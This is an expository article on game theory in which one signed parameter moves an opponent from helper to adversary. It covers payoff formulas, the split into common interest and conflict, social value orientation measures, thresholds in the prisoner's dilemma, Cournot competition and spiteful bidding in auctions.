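# Games with an Adjustable Opponent: One Signed Parameter from Collaboration to Opposition

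## Making the other player a helper or an adversary: the basic ideas

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which an agent's result depends on other agents' choices as well as its own. The agents may be people, firms or computer programs. Most textbook games fix every agent's goals at the outset. A smaller body of work uses a single signed number to adjust one agent's goals. That agent helps the other when the number is positive and opposes it when the number is negative. Near zero, its motives are mixed or its efforts weak. This work also draws on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards.

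### One game, two opponents

Two agents, a player and an opponent, each pick heads or tails in secret and then reveal their choices. The player gets a payoff of +1 if the choices match and −1 if they differ. A payoff measures how good an outcome is for the agent that receives it. These rules don't specify the opponent's goal. If the opponent wants the player to win, both want to match, and this is a coordination game. If the opponent wants the player to lose, the game is matching pennies, a standard example in game theory. *Higher-Order Game Theory* (2015) describes the two goals in matching pennies as coordination, or trying to make the same choice, and differentiation, or trying to make a different one.

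| Player picks | Opponent picks | Player's payoff | Payoff of a helpful opponent | Payoff of a hostile opponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| heads | heads | +1 | +1 | −1 |
| heads | tails | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| tails | heads | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| tails | tails | +1 | +1 | −1 |

The last two columns differ only in sign. Grau-Moya, Leibfried and Bou-Ammar (2018), in *Balancing Two-Player Stochastic Games with Soft Q-Learning*, use "opponent" even for a helper, which sounds odd but avoids changing the noun whenever the number crosses zero. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, use "opponent" only for pure conflict and "co-player" elsewhere.

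A strategy is a plan for choosing an action, such as "always heads". A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, as in "heads three times out of four". A best reply is a strategy that gives an agent its highest expected payoff against the other agent's strategy. If the opponent picks heads with probability q, the player expects q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails, so heads is the best reply when q is above one half and tails when it is below. This is true whether the opponent is helpful or hostile, but changing the sign of the parameter reverses the opponent's own best replies. If the player leans towards heads, a helpful opponent picks heads and a hostile one picks tails.

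In a Nash equilibrium, every agent's strategy is a best reply to the others', so no agent gains by changing alone. The coordination game has an equilibrium in which both agents always pick heads and another in which both always pick tails, and each of these equilibria gives the player +1. Neither is an equilibrium in matching pennies, because a hostile opponent would switch sides, the player would follow, and the opponent would switch again. The only equilibrium in that game has both agents choosing heads or tails with equal probability, which gives the player 0 on average.

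But fifty-fifty is also an equilibrium of the coordination game, and it gives the player 0 there too. Two agents who want the same thing but have no way of settling on heads or tails can do as badly as two enemies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) calls this kind of failure miscoordination. The sign determines what the opponent wants, but the player's payoff also depends on which equilibrium they reach.

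### From shared interests to opposed ones

The coordination game is a common-payoff game, or team game, in which all agents receive the same payoff. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. In mixed-motive games, the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict.

The first category is narrower than it looks. Two agents who each want a prize that only one can win do not share an objective, even though they want the same thing. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of team-mates who both want to win the match but would each also like to score the winning point, which makes even a sports team slightly mixed-motive.

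Most games mix common and conflicting interests. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) draws on Robinson and Goforth's classification of games with two players and two actions each, which distinguishes games only by how each player ranks the four outcomes. There are 144 such games, and the overwhelming majority contain some common interest. With a third agent, pure conflict almost disappears, because some pair can usually gain by combining against the third. Yet in a rough keyword count, the paper found that machine learning and reinforcement learning papers directed around 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on pure conflict, compared with 2% for economics papers and 4% for other multi-agent papers. Convenience explains some of this. In a two-player zero-sum game, the strategy with the best guaranteed result is also an equilibrium strategy, and a standard optimisation method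 finds it efficiently. An adjustable opponent lets researchers start from pure conflict and add common interest gradually.

### What rescaling leaves alone

Payoffs have no natural unit. Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by the same positive constant, or adding the same amount to all of them, does not change its best replies. For example, an action with a payoff of 3 still beats one with a payoff of 2 after both payoffs are multiplied by 5 and raised by 10. Nash equilibria consist of best replies, so they do not change either. The added amount can also depend on what the other agent does. In an example from *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021), player 1 receives an extra 10 dollars whenever player 2 uses a particular strategy. This makes player 1 happier but gives player 1 no reason to act differently.

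Multiplying payoffs by a negative number reverses every comparison and turns best replies into worst ones, so it is not just a change of units. Tewolde also proved that, among transformations that rewrite each agent's payoff outcome by outcome, only positive scaling with added amounts of this kind preserves best replies in every game.

Suppose the opponent's payoff in heads or tails is λ times the player's. The opponent helps in exactly the same way at λ = 0.1 as at λ = 1, because multiplying payoffs by a positive number doesn't change which choice is best. Lowering λ therefore doesn't make the opponent gradually less helpful. Its behavior stays the same until λ reaches zero, where it becomes indifferent to the outcome. The size of λ matters only if the opponent has payoffs of its own that compete with its interest in the player, or if its way of choosing depends on how large the stakes are.

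When the opponent has its own payoffs, rescaling its whole objective is harmless, but rescaling only one part changes the balance between its interests and the player's. If a designer switches the player's payoffs from dollars to cents and leaves the opponent's in dollars, the player's interests in effect get 100 times as much weight. The same λ can therefore represent different degrees of goodwill in different games.

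### Games that unfold over time

Heads or tails ends after one move, but most of the experiments with trained agents use games with many steps, called stochastic games or Markov games. At each step the game is in some state. In the video game Pong, for instance, the state consists of the positions and velocities of the ball and the two paddles. The agents act, each receives a reward, and the game moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and on everyone's actions. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. It corresponds to a strategy in a one-move game.

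The value of an action, or Q-value, is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

Q(s, a) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here s is the current state, a is the action, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of +1 three steps from now counts as about 0.73.

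An agent's Q-values depend on how the other agent behaves. A step towards a doorway has a high value if the other agent will move aside and a very low one if it will stand in the way. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015) point out in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that when both agents are learning, each has to learn values that shift as the other improves.

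Adding a constant to every reward shifts the total by a fixed amount only when the number of rewarded events is fixed. In Coins, a game in which two players collect coloured coins, a player earns +1 for any coin, but the other player loses 2 if the coin was their colour. *Warmth and competence in human-agent cooperation* (2022) describes a version that adds 2 to each of these rewards so that none is negative, and notes that this preserves the dilemma. It does in the sense that matters most there, since a player still earns the same from either colour and the other player still does worse when the wrong colour is taken. But the players' joint reward from a wrong-coloured coin rises from −1 to +3, so the pair now does better by taking such a coin than by leaving it, when before it did worse.

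### Two places to put the number

A designer can write the signed number into the opponent's payoffs. Let u_P and u_O be the base payoffs, what player and opponent each get from the game before any tuning. The opponent then tries to maximise

u_O + λu_P

where λ is the regard coefficient, the weight the opponent's objective puts on the player's payoff. At +1 the opponent counts the player's payoff as fully as its own, at −1 it subtracts it, and at 0 it ignores it.

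The parameter can instead go in the opponent's decision rule, as in the soft Q-learning method of Grau-Moya and colleagues. Their opponent has no payoffs of its own and responds only to the player's reward. The parameter is β, a signed inverse temperature. When β is large and positive, the opponent nearly always picks the best actions for the player, and when it is large and negative, the worst. The name comes from physics, where a higher temperature means more disorder, so a β near zero corresponds to a high temperature and nearly random behaviour. At exactly zero, the opponent follows a reference policy, its default behaviour, which is uniformly random in their paper.

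So a setting of zero makes the opponent selfish in the λ scheme and random in the β scheme, though both are neutral in some sense. The difference matters in heads or tails once the opponent has a small interest of its own, such as half a point whenever it picks heads, whatever the player does. With λ = 0, the opponent always picks heads, and the player soon learns to do the same and then gets +1 every round. With β = 0, the opponent tosses a fair coin, and the player averages 0 with any strategy.

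A selfish opponent is not always this convenient. If its own payoffs rewarded mismatching, the game would already be matching pennies at λ = 0, whereas a random opponent ignores the payoffs in every game. The two parameters also behave differently near zero. With the half-point prize in place, an opponent with λ = 0.1 still picks heads every time, because the prize is worth more to it than what it could do for the player. An opponent with β = 0.1 already favours the player slightly, provided the player chooses one side more often than the other.

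### Tuning one agent or both

In one-sided tuning only the opponent's objective changes. In two-sided tuning the same parameter changes both agents' objectives. The Pong experiment of Tampuu and colleagues is two-sided: they varied what either agent received for scoring a point. (In their notation +1 is the competitive end, the reverse of the convention here.)

*Preference-based opponent shaping in differentiable games* (2024) uses a more general form, with a separate coefficient for each agent. It works with losses, which agents try to make small, and replaces L₁ and L₂ with

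L₁ + c₁L₂ and L₂ + c₂L₁

Holding c₁ at zero and varying c₂ gives one-sided tuning, while tying the two coefficients together gives two-sided tuning. The paper shows that when c₁c₂ = 1, one objective is a multiple of the other, and treats this as the point of greatest cooperation. That interpretation holds only if the coefficients are positive. Two coefficients of −1 also multiply to 1, but they produce L₁ − L₂ and L₂ − L₁, which are exact opposites. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) avoids the problem by keeping each agent's weight on the other between 0 and 1, but this excludes hostility.

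The ends of the scale mean different things depending on whether both agents' regard coefficients are tuned or only the opponent's. With both coefficients at +1, both agents maximise u_P + u_O, so any base game becomes a common-payoff game. With both at −1, the player maximises u_P − u_O and the opponent maximises u_O − u_P, so any base game becomes zero-sum. Tuning only the opponent's coefficient generally produces neither. At λ = −1, the player still maximises u_P while the opponent maximises u_O − u_P. These sum to u_O, so the game is strictly zero-sum only if u_O is zero throughout, as in the first version of heads or tails. If u_O is some other constant, the game is equivalent to a zero-sum game.

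One-sided tuning has the advantage that the player's payoffs mean the same thing at every setting, so the player's score directly measures how much the opponent helped or hurt. Under two-sided tuning the player changes too, and a lower u_P might reflect a more hostile opponent or a player that now puts effort into hurting the opponent. Experimenters then need measures that do not depend on the reward. Tampuu and colleagues, for example, counted how often the ball bounced between the paddles before someone lost the point.

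### Why tune an opponent at all

Grau-Moya and colleagues want an adjustable opponent to keep games entertaining. Video game players quickly lose interest in an adversary they cannot beat, and standard learning methods for games aim at optimal play, with no setting for an easier opponent.

Others want a controlled experiment. Tampuu and colleagues chose Pong partly because a simple change of reward switches it between competition and cooperation. The screen, controls and learning algorithm stay the same, so if the agents behave differently under a different reward, the reward is probably the cause. Comparing a cooperative game with a separate competitive one would not support that inference.

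The remaining use is to prepare an agent for a shared environment, where it will meet others whose goals it has not seen before. Du and colleagues argue that such an agent has to cooperate with like-minded partners without letting the rest exploit it, and that a core difficulty is exposing it to enough variety during training. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also lists evaluation against diverse co-players as a research direction. Adjusting a signed parameter is an easy way to produce partners ranging from devoted to malicious, in whatever proportions the designer likes. But these partners differ only in how much they want to help or harm the agent. Real strangers also bring unfamiliar conventions, which can make even a friendly one dangerous, such as a driver who keeps to the other side of the road.

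## Writing the parameter into the opponent's payoffs

A designer who puts the signed parameter λ into the opponent's payoffs has to decide how much weight the opponent's own payoff keeps as λ moves away from zero. Under u_O + λu_P that weight stays the same, so an opponent at λ = 1 values its own payoff as much as a selfish opponent does. Other formulas reduce the weight as the opponent becomes more friendly or more hostile to the player.

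### Three formulas and their endpoints

The opponent can maximise any of these:

(A) u_O + λu_P

(B) (1 − |λ|)u_O + λu_P

(C) cos θ · u_O + sin θ · u_P

In A and B, λ runs from −1 to 1. B uses |λ|, the absolute value of λ, so the opponent's own payoff loses exactly the weight that the player's payoff gains. Formula C replaces λ with an angle θ, which psychologists call social value orientation. At 0° the opponent is selfish, at 90° it wants only to raise the player's payoff, and at −90° it wants only to lower it.

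Multiplying an objective by a positive number doesn't change the opponent's choices, so only the ratio of the two weights matters. The weight on u_P divided by the weight on u_O is λ in A, λ/(1 − |λ|) in B and tan θ in C. Since tan 45° = 1, A covers the angles from −45° to 45°. In B, the magnitude of the ratio grows without limit as λ approaches 1 or −1, so B covers the angles from −90° to 90°.

| What the opponent wants | λ in A | λ in B | θ |
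|---|---|---|---|
| only to lower u_P | out of reach | −1 | −90° |
| to raise u_O − u_P | −1 | −1/2 | −45° |
| only to raise u_O | 0 | 0 | 0° |
| to raise u_O + u_P | 1 | 1/2 | 45° |
| only to raise u_P | out of reach | 1 | 90° |

If only the opponent is tuned, then under B at λ = 1 it maximises u_P, as the player does, so any base game becomes an exact common-payoff game. At λ = −1 the opponent maximises −u_P, and the game is exactly zero-sum. Tuning only the opponent under A generally produces neither kind of game, because the opponent's objective always includes u_O.

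In matching pennies, an extreme case, u_O = −u_P, so formula A gives the opponent a payoff of (λ − 1)u_P. The opponent is hostile whenever λ is below 1 and indifferent when λ is 1. Formula B gives it (2λ − 1)u_P for positive λ, so it starts helping once λ passes one half.

Formula A reaches both endpoints exactly when both agents use it. If both use formula B instead, they play the same two games at λ = 1/2 and λ = −1/2, and values of λ further from zero go past them. At λ = 1 each agent pursues only the other's payoff, which can put them in conflict again, as when two people at a doorway each want only that the other goes first.

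### Common interest and conflict

Any two-player game splits into a part in which the agents want the same thing and a part in which they want opposite things. Let T be half the sum of the payoffs and C half the difference:

T = (u_P + u_O)/2 and C = (u_P − u_O)/2

Adding and subtracting these gives u_P = T + C and u_O = T − C. Both agents gain when T rises, while a rise in C gives the player exactly what the opponent loses. The two payoffs determine T and C, so this is the only way to split the game into a common-payoff game and a zero-sum game.

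*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) illustrates the split with two hot-dog sellers in a beach town. Each seller takes a cart either to the airport, which has 80 customers, or to the beach, which has 200. If both choose the same place, they share its customers equally. One seller, here the player, makes $3 per customer, and the other makes $1.

| Player | Opponent | u_P | u_O | T | C |
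|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| airport | airport | 120 | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| airport | beach | 240 | 200 | 220 | 20 |
| beach | airport | 600 | 80 | 340 | 260 |
| beach | beach | 300 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

Each seller earns more at the beach whatever the other does, so without an agreement both go there and make $400 between them. The common-interest part is highest when the player has the beach alone, at $340 each or $680 in total. But the conflict part is worst for the opponent in that outcome. If the sellers cared only about the conflict part, C, both would go to the beach, the player to raise C and the opponent to hold it down to 100.

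Kalai and Kalai use the two parts to price a deal. Each seller gets $340, the best common result, and then $100 moves from the opponent to the player to reflect the player's stronger position. This leaves the player with $440 and the opponent with $240. To carry out the deal, the player takes the beach, earns $600 and pays the opponent $160 to stay away. This requires a binding agreement and side payments. An adjustable opponent can lead to the same locations without either, because it changes what the sellers want.

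When both agents use formula A, the player's objective becomes

u_P + λu_O = (T + C) + λ(T − C) = (1 + λ)T + (1 − λ)C

and the opponent's becomes (1 + λ)T − (1 − λ)C. So λ changes the balance between common interest and conflict. At λ = 0.5, common interest has three times the weight of conflict, and at λ = −0.5 the proportions are reversed. At λ = 1 the conflict part drops out completely, and at λ = −1 the common-interest part does.

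With one-sided tuning, the player still maximises T + C. The split into T and C also explains the trouble with two-sided B at λ = 1. Swapping the payoffs gives the player T − C and the opponent T + C, so the game has as much conflict as the untuned game, with the sides exchanged. The payoff correlation Γ, a related summary of a base game, is positive when T varies more across outcomes than C does.

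### Fixing the units

In the hot-dog game, the player prefers the beach whatever the opponent does. An opponent tuned by formula A also chooses the beach at low λ, but moves to the airport once 80 + 600λ exceeds 100 + 300λ, which happens above λ = 1/15, or about 0.07. Such a small λ is enough because the move costs the opponent only $20 and brings the player $300.

If the player's profits are recorded in thousands of dollars and the opponent's in dollars, the opponent moves when 80 + 0.6λ exceeds 100 + 0.3λ, which needs a λ of about 67. No setting between −1 and 1 has any effect, although nobody's earnings have changed. Formula B works better because its switching point moves from about 0.06 to 0.985, which is still within range, and its endpoints don't depend on units, since each contains only one agent's payoff. The settings in between do depend on units, and so do the angles.

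The split into T and C has the same weakness. Matching pennies is pure conflict, with T equal to zero in every outcome. Tripling the player's payoffs makes T +1 when the coins match and −1 when they differ. This changes no best reply, but the game now appears to contain some common interest.

Kalai and Kalai avoid the problem by assuming that payoffs are in money and that each agent values every dollar equally. Designers of artificial games usually have no common currency. They could divide each agent's payoffs by the gap between its best and worst outcomes, but then one disastrous outcome that nobody chooses would change the meaning of λ everywhere else in the game.

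### Larger groups and mutual regard

With more than two agents, the scale is no longer symmetrical. Suppose each of n agents maximises its own payoff plus λ times the payoff of every other agent. When the objectives are added up, each base payoff appears once with weight 1 and n − 1 times with weight λ, so the total is

(1 + (n − 1)λ) × (sum of base payoffs)

The game is zero-sum when the agents' objectives sum to zero for every outcome, which happens at λ = −1/(n − 1). That is −1 for two agents, −1/2 for three and −1/10 for eleven. At this setting, each agent maximises its own payoff minus the average of the others'. If three agents use λ = −1 instead, their objectives add up to minus the sum of the base payoffs, so all three objectives can rise when everyone's base payoff falls. The agents have a common payoff at λ = 1, however many there are. Kalai and Kalai (2010), in *Engineering Cooperation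 in Two-Player Strategic Games*, note that the split into common interest and conflict extends to games with more than two players, but that zero-sum games of that size have no simple solution.

Another complication comes from what exactly the agents care about. In formulas A to C, an agent cares about the other's base payoff. People who are fond of each other may care about the other's total satisfaction, which includes the pleasure that the other takes in theirs. For two agents this gives

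v₁ = u₁ + λv₂ and v₂ = u₂ + λv₁

where v is total satisfaction. Substituting the second equation into the first gives v₁ = u₁ + λu₂ + λ²v₁, and therefore

v₁ = (u₁ + λu₂)/(1 − λ²)

When λ is between −1 and 1, the divisor is a positive constant, so the agents make the same choices as under two-sided A. As λ approaches 1 or −1, their satisfaction grows without limit, and at those values the equations usually have no solution. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) gives the example of two people who are each exactly one unit happier than the other.

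Past the endpoint the results become absurd. With a weight of 2 the divisor is −3, so a rise in either agent's base payoff makes both worse off, even though each cares about the other. Ray and Vohra quote the economist David Pearce's explanation that if one agent loses a unit, the other loses 2, the first then loses another 4, and the losses keep growing. At a weight of 0.5, each loss is half the one before, so the total is finite.

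Larger groups reach the breaking point at smaller weights. With equal positive weights it is 1/(n − 1), so three agents reach it when each puts a weight of one half on each other agent's satisfaction. *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) analyses well-behaved systems of this kind with the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices, which roughly means that each agent's weight on itself exceeds its combined weight on everyone else. One-sided tuning avoids the problem because the player puts no weight on the opponent's satisfaction, so there is no feedback and the player's total satisfaction is just u_P.

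Ray and Vohra also proved that if agents affect each other only through their satisfaction and the system is well behaved, no agent can be made better off than at an equilibrium without making another worse off. This holds whether the agents love or hate each other. The theorem doesn't carry over to ordinary games tuned by formula A, where one agent's action can directly change the other's base payoff. The prisoner's dilemma, in which each agent gains by betraying the other but both lose if both do it, fits Ray and Vohra's framework only if the system is not well behaved.

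### From sympathy to spite

Formula A dates back to Edgeworth's *Mathematical Psychics* (1881), which considers how two people would negotiate a contract if they had some sympathy for each other. In a footnote, the first person maximises P + λΠ, where P is that person's own utility, Π is the other's, and λ, the same letter as in Formula A, is "a coefficient of effective sympathy". The second person has a separate coefficient, μ.

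Two selfish bargainers can get stuck at many different deals, because any change from one of these deals would hurt one side. Edgeworth argued that as λ and μ rise, this range narrows towards the single deal with the greatest total utility. He placed most people between selfishness and full sympathy, so that a neighbour's happiness "counts for a fraction", and the fraction shrinks with social distance. He dealt with the units problem by assuming that all pleasures are commensurable and proposing the smallest noticeable increase in pleasure as the unit. His coefficients are positive, so the account doesn't cover hostility.

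Psychologists brought in the negative side when they began measuring social value orientation. Their usual method is to have people divide money or points between themselves and a stranger. The measure of Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf (2011), in *Measuring Social Value Orientation*, has six choices, each along a line between two allocations. One line runs from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other to 50 for oneself and 100 for the other. The score is

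arctan[(average given to other − 50)/(average kept − 50)]

Scores above 57.15° count as altruistic, those from 22.45° to 57.15° as prosocial, those from −12.04° to 22.45° as individualistic, and anything lower as competitive.

These scores differ from θ, though both are angles. A perfect altruist has θ = 90° but scores 61.39°. A perfect competitor, who maximises the difference between the two allocations, has θ = −45° but scores −16.26°. Someone who only wanted to minimise the other person's allocation would make the same six choices as the competitor, so the measure can't distinguish rivalry from pure malice. Crosetto, Weisel and Winter (2019) take the tangent of one respondent's score, 22.8°, to get a weight of 0.42 on the other's payoff. The same conversion would give the perfect competitor a weight of −0.29 instead of the true −1.

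Murphy and colleagues tested 56 people at a European university with their six-choice measure and two older ones, using a lottery to decide which choices to pay out in real money. Averaged over all the measures and sessions, about 59% of people were prosocial, 35% individualistic and 3% competitive. When people took the six-choice measure again a week later, 89% were classified in the same category, compared with about 70% for the older measures. In a separate group of 100 people, those with higher scores tended to cooperate more in a prisoner's dilemma, but the correlation was only 0.24.

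*Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* (2021), an independent test on students, also found this measure the most consistent on retesting, but found that it sorts random answers unevenly. Random answers average about 22.6°, on the border between individualistic and prosocial, so someone who answers at random looks mildly generous and is almost never classed as competitive. Reinforcement learning researchers have since used the angle to set the rewards of trained agents.

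*Modeling Altruism and Spitefulness in Experiments* (Levine, 1998) estimates the coefficient from how people play games. One is the ultimatum game, in which one person demands a share of $10 and the other either accepts the rest or rejects the deal, leaving both with nothing. Responders in four countries rejected 35% of demands for roughly $7 or more, although a selfish responder would accept any positive amount. Accepting a $7 demand is worth 3 + 7w to a responder who puts weight w on the proposer's money, so rejecting it makes sense only if w is below −3/7, or about −0.43.

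The trouble is that the proposers came from the same population. Someone with a weight of −3/7 should demand $7, which is worth 3.71 after allowing for rejections, instead of $6, which is worth 3.43. Yet about half of the proposers asked for around $6. Levine concluded that a fixed weight cannot explain both sides of the game and made the weight depend on the other person's character:

weight of i on j = (a_i + r·a_j)/(1 + r)

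Here a_i is person i's own disposition, a_j is the other's disposition as i sees it, and r, between 0 and 1, is how much that impression matters. (Levine uses λ for r.) The estimates put 20% of people at a = −0.9, 52% at −0.22 and 28% at 0.29, with r = 0.45. Together they imply these weights:

| | towards a spiteful person | towards a middling person | towards an altruistic person |
|---|---|---|---|
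| Spiteful (20%) | −0.90 | −0.69 | −0.53 |
| Middling (52%) | −0.43 | −0.22 | −0.06 |
| Altruistic (28%) | −0.08 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

A high demand signals that the proposer is spiteful, and even altruists feel slightly hostile towards spiteful people. The signal pushes a middling responder to −0.43, the value at which accepting and rejecting are equally good.

The altruists' figure comes from the last move of another game, in which 18% of players gave up $1.60 so the other person would get $5.60 more. Levine then applied the estimates unchanged to that game's earlier moves. Players' departures from the model's best choices cost them about 1.5 cents per game on average, compared with 14.5 cents if everyone is assumed to be selfish. The individual estimates are less certain than this result suggests, because the ultimatum data are consistent with any middling value between about −0.30 and −0.10,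 and Levine picked from that range somewhat arbitrarily. The model also rules out simple gifts, because a player with a weight below 1 always values a dollar kept more than a dollar given away. People do make such gifts in experiments.

Levine's population is much nastier than the one Murphy and colleagues found. The six-choice measure classifies anyone with a weight between about −0.43 and 0.41 as individualistic. Levine's middling and altruistic groups both fall in that range when facing an average stranger. His estimates therefore predict 80% individualists, 20% competitors and no prosocial people, whereas Murphy and colleagues found a prosocial majority.

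The most likely reason is that a responder in the ultimatum game has just received a demand, while someone dividing points with a stranger has nothing to retaliate against. Levine discusses a one-shot experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues in which people could be spiteful but very few were. The experiment had four players instead of two. If spite is a wish to outdo the others, the weight on each opponent should shrink as the group grows, as it does at the zero-sum point of −1/(n − 1). But dividing the estimated spite by the number of opponents still predicted far more spite than players showed. Levine took this as evidence that people were partly reciprocating earlier treatment, which no fixed coefficient can capture.

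## How equilibria change as the parameter moves

A small change in λ changes an agent's objective slightly but may not change what the agent does. If there are only two actions, the better one stays better until λ crosses a threshold, and then the agent switches to the other. If the agent chooses from a continuous range, as a firm does when deciding how much to produce, its behaviour can shift gradually.

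### Thresholds in the prisoner's dilemma

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two agents cooperates or defects. Suppose an agent gets T = 5 for defecting against a cooperator, R = 3 if both cooperate, P = 1 if both defect and S = 0 for cooperating against a defector. Under two-sided formula A, each agent adds λ times the other's payoff to its own.

| This agent | Other agent | Base payoff | Tuned payoff |
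|---|---|---|---|
| cooperates | cooperates | 3 | 3 + 3λ |
| defects | cooperates | 5 | 5 |
| cooperates | defects | 0 | 5λ |
| defects | defects | 1 | 1 + λ |

Cooperating is better against a cooperator when 3 + 3λ > 5, which simplifies to λ > 2/3. It is better against a defector when 5λ > 1 + λ, which simplifies to λ > 1/4. So whatever the other does, each agent defects when λ is below 1/4 and cooperates when λ is above 2/3.

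Between the two thresholds, λ = 1/4 and λ = 2/3, each agent wants to do the opposite of the other. This is the game of Chicken, named after two drivers who speed towards each other, each hoping the other will swerve. It has two equilibria, in each of which one agent cooperates and gets 0 while the other defects and gets 5. As λ rises from −1 to 1, the pair's combined base payoff stays at 2 until λ reaches 1/4, then rises to 5, and rises again to 6 at 2/3. Negative values of λ have no effect on the outcome because selfish agents, at λ = 0, already defect.

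Chicken also has an equilibrium in which both agents randomise, cooperating with probability (4λ − 1)/(1 + λ). This probability rises smoothly from 0 at λ = 1/4 to 1 at λ = 2/3, so a designer who saw only the average behaviour of a large population might not notice any jump.

For any prisoner's dilemma, the two thresholds are:

- against a cooperator, (T − R)/(R − S)
- against a defector, (P − S)/(T − P)

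In each fraction, the numerator is the payoff the agent loses by cooperating, and the denominator is the payoff the other agent gains. An agent cooperates once λ exceeds this ratio.

The order of the thresholds matters as much as their size. With payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 0, the thresholds for cooperating are 1/3 against a cooperator and 1 against a defector. Between those values each agent wants to match the other, so both cooperating and both defecting are equilibria. This is a Stag Hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all take part. Two agents with λ = 0.5 might earn 3 each or 2 each, depending on what each expects of the other. If λ changes slowly, a pair that starts out defecting at zero can go on defecting until λ rises to 1, and a pair that starts out cooperating at 1 can go on cooperating until λ falls to 1/3.

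In the middle range, the game is Chicken if T + S is greater than R + P, which means that the first agent to cooperate adds more to the pair's earnings than the second does. If T + S is smaller, the game is a Stag Hunt. If the two sums are equal, the thresholds coincide and there is no middle range.

More goodwill can even make both agents worse off. The Stag Hunt has a third equilibrium in which each agent cooperates with probability (2 − 2λ)/(1 + λ). Each agent's average base payoff there is 2.44 at λ = 0.5 but only 2.05 at λ = 0.8. This equilibrium is unstable, because if one agent cooperates slightly more often, the other's best reply is to cooperate every time. Milchtaich (2012) proved in *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* that when all agents in a symmetric game share the same coefficient and it rises continuously, their payoffs can fall only at unstable equilibria.

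### A helpful opponent and a selfish player

If only the opponent is tuned, the player defects at every setting because its payoffs never change. In the first game (5, 3, 1, 0), the opponent also defects until λ passes 1/4. Above that, it cooperates even though the player defects, so the player gets 5 and the opponent gets 0. Mutual cooperation never occurs, although it has the highest total payoff.

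In the second game (4, 3, 2, 0), the opponent cooperates with a defector only if λ is above 1. Formula A's scale ends at 1, so the player gets 2 at every λ below that. An opponent with λ = 0.9 therefore gives the player four extra points in the first prisoner's dilemma but none in the second.

### Two firms choosing how much to produce

Economists use a quantity game, called Cournot competition, to study markets with few sellers. Suppose two firms make the same product, and the price minus the cost of making one unit is 12 − Q, where Q is their total output. A firm that makes q units earns q(12 − Q). Under two-sided formula A, firm 1 maximises

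(q₁ + λq₂)(12 − q₁ − q₂)

Setting the derivative with respect to q₁ to zero gives its best reply, q₁ = (12 − (1 + λ)q₂)/2. Firm 2's is the mirror image, and if both produce the same amount, total output is

Q = 24/(3 + λ)

| λ | Total output | Profit per unit | Each firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 9.6 | 2.4 | 11.5 |
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 6.9 | 5.1 | 17.6 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 18 |

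The equilibrium in this game changes without jumps as λ moves. At λ = 1 the firms cooperate, which is known as collusion in competition law, and together they produce what a monopolist would. At λ = −1 they produce as much as a fully competitive market and make no profit. Customers prefer λ = −1 because output is highest and the price lowest there.

The smooth rise in profit depends on the shape of demand. In Milchtaich's example with a different demand curve, the game has two symmetric equilibria. As λ rises, profits rise at the stable equilibrium and fall at the unstable one.

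Under one-sided tuning, the selfish player's best reply is (12 − q_O)/2, where q_O is the opponent's output. Combining this with the opponent's best reply gives a different equilibrium, in which the player produces 12/(3 − λ) and the opponent produces 12(1 − λ)/(3 − λ).

| Opponent's λ | Player's output | Opponent's output | Player's profit | Opponent's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 18 |
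| 0 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 16 |
| 1 | 6 | 0 | 36 | 0 |

At λ = 1 the opponent leaves the market to the player. At λ = −1 it produces 6 units whatever the player does, and the player, expecting this, cuts back to 3. The opponent then earns 18, more than it would if it were selfish. This is the same outcome it would get as a Stackelberg leader, which commits to its output before the player responds.

The opponent's own profit is 144(1 − λ)/(3 − λ)², which is highest at λ = −1 and falls if the opponent is more hostile than that. An opponent that cared only about hurting the player, as under formula B at λ = −1, would produce at least 12 units, and neither firm would earn anything.

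An owner who cares only about profit could therefore gain by hiring a manager who tries to beat the other firm. In *The Spite Motive and Equilibrium Behavior in Auctions*, Morgan, Steiglitz and Reis (2003) cite work by Koçkesen, Ok and Sethi, who studied relative-profit objectives in a general setting and applied them to this kind of delegation.

The advantage disappears when both owners do this. If each owner publicly sets their manager's λ before production starts, the only equilibrium with equal coefficients is λ = −1/3 for both. Each firm then produces 4.5 units and earns 13.5, less than the 16 it would earn if both managers were selfish. The owners therefore face a new prisoner's dilemma, in which making a manager hostile is the equivalent of defecting.

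### Spiteful bidding

Hostility does not raise the opponent's profit in every market. In a second-price sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A selfish bidder should bid what the item is worth to it, because its bid determines whether it wins but not what it pays. A spiteful bidder has a reason to bid higher, since a losing bid can set the winner's price.

*Asymmetric Spite in Auctions* (Sharma and Sandholm, 2010) gives an example in which two bidders, both with λ = −0.1, value an item at 5 and 10. If both bid their true values, the second bidder pays 5 and gains 5, which the first bidder counts as a loss of 0.5. If the first bidder bids 8 instead, the winner's gain falls to 2 and the first bidder's loss to 0.2. But the first bidder risks winning the item at a loss. If the other bidder had valued it at only 7, the first bidder would have paid 7 for something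 worth 5 to it.

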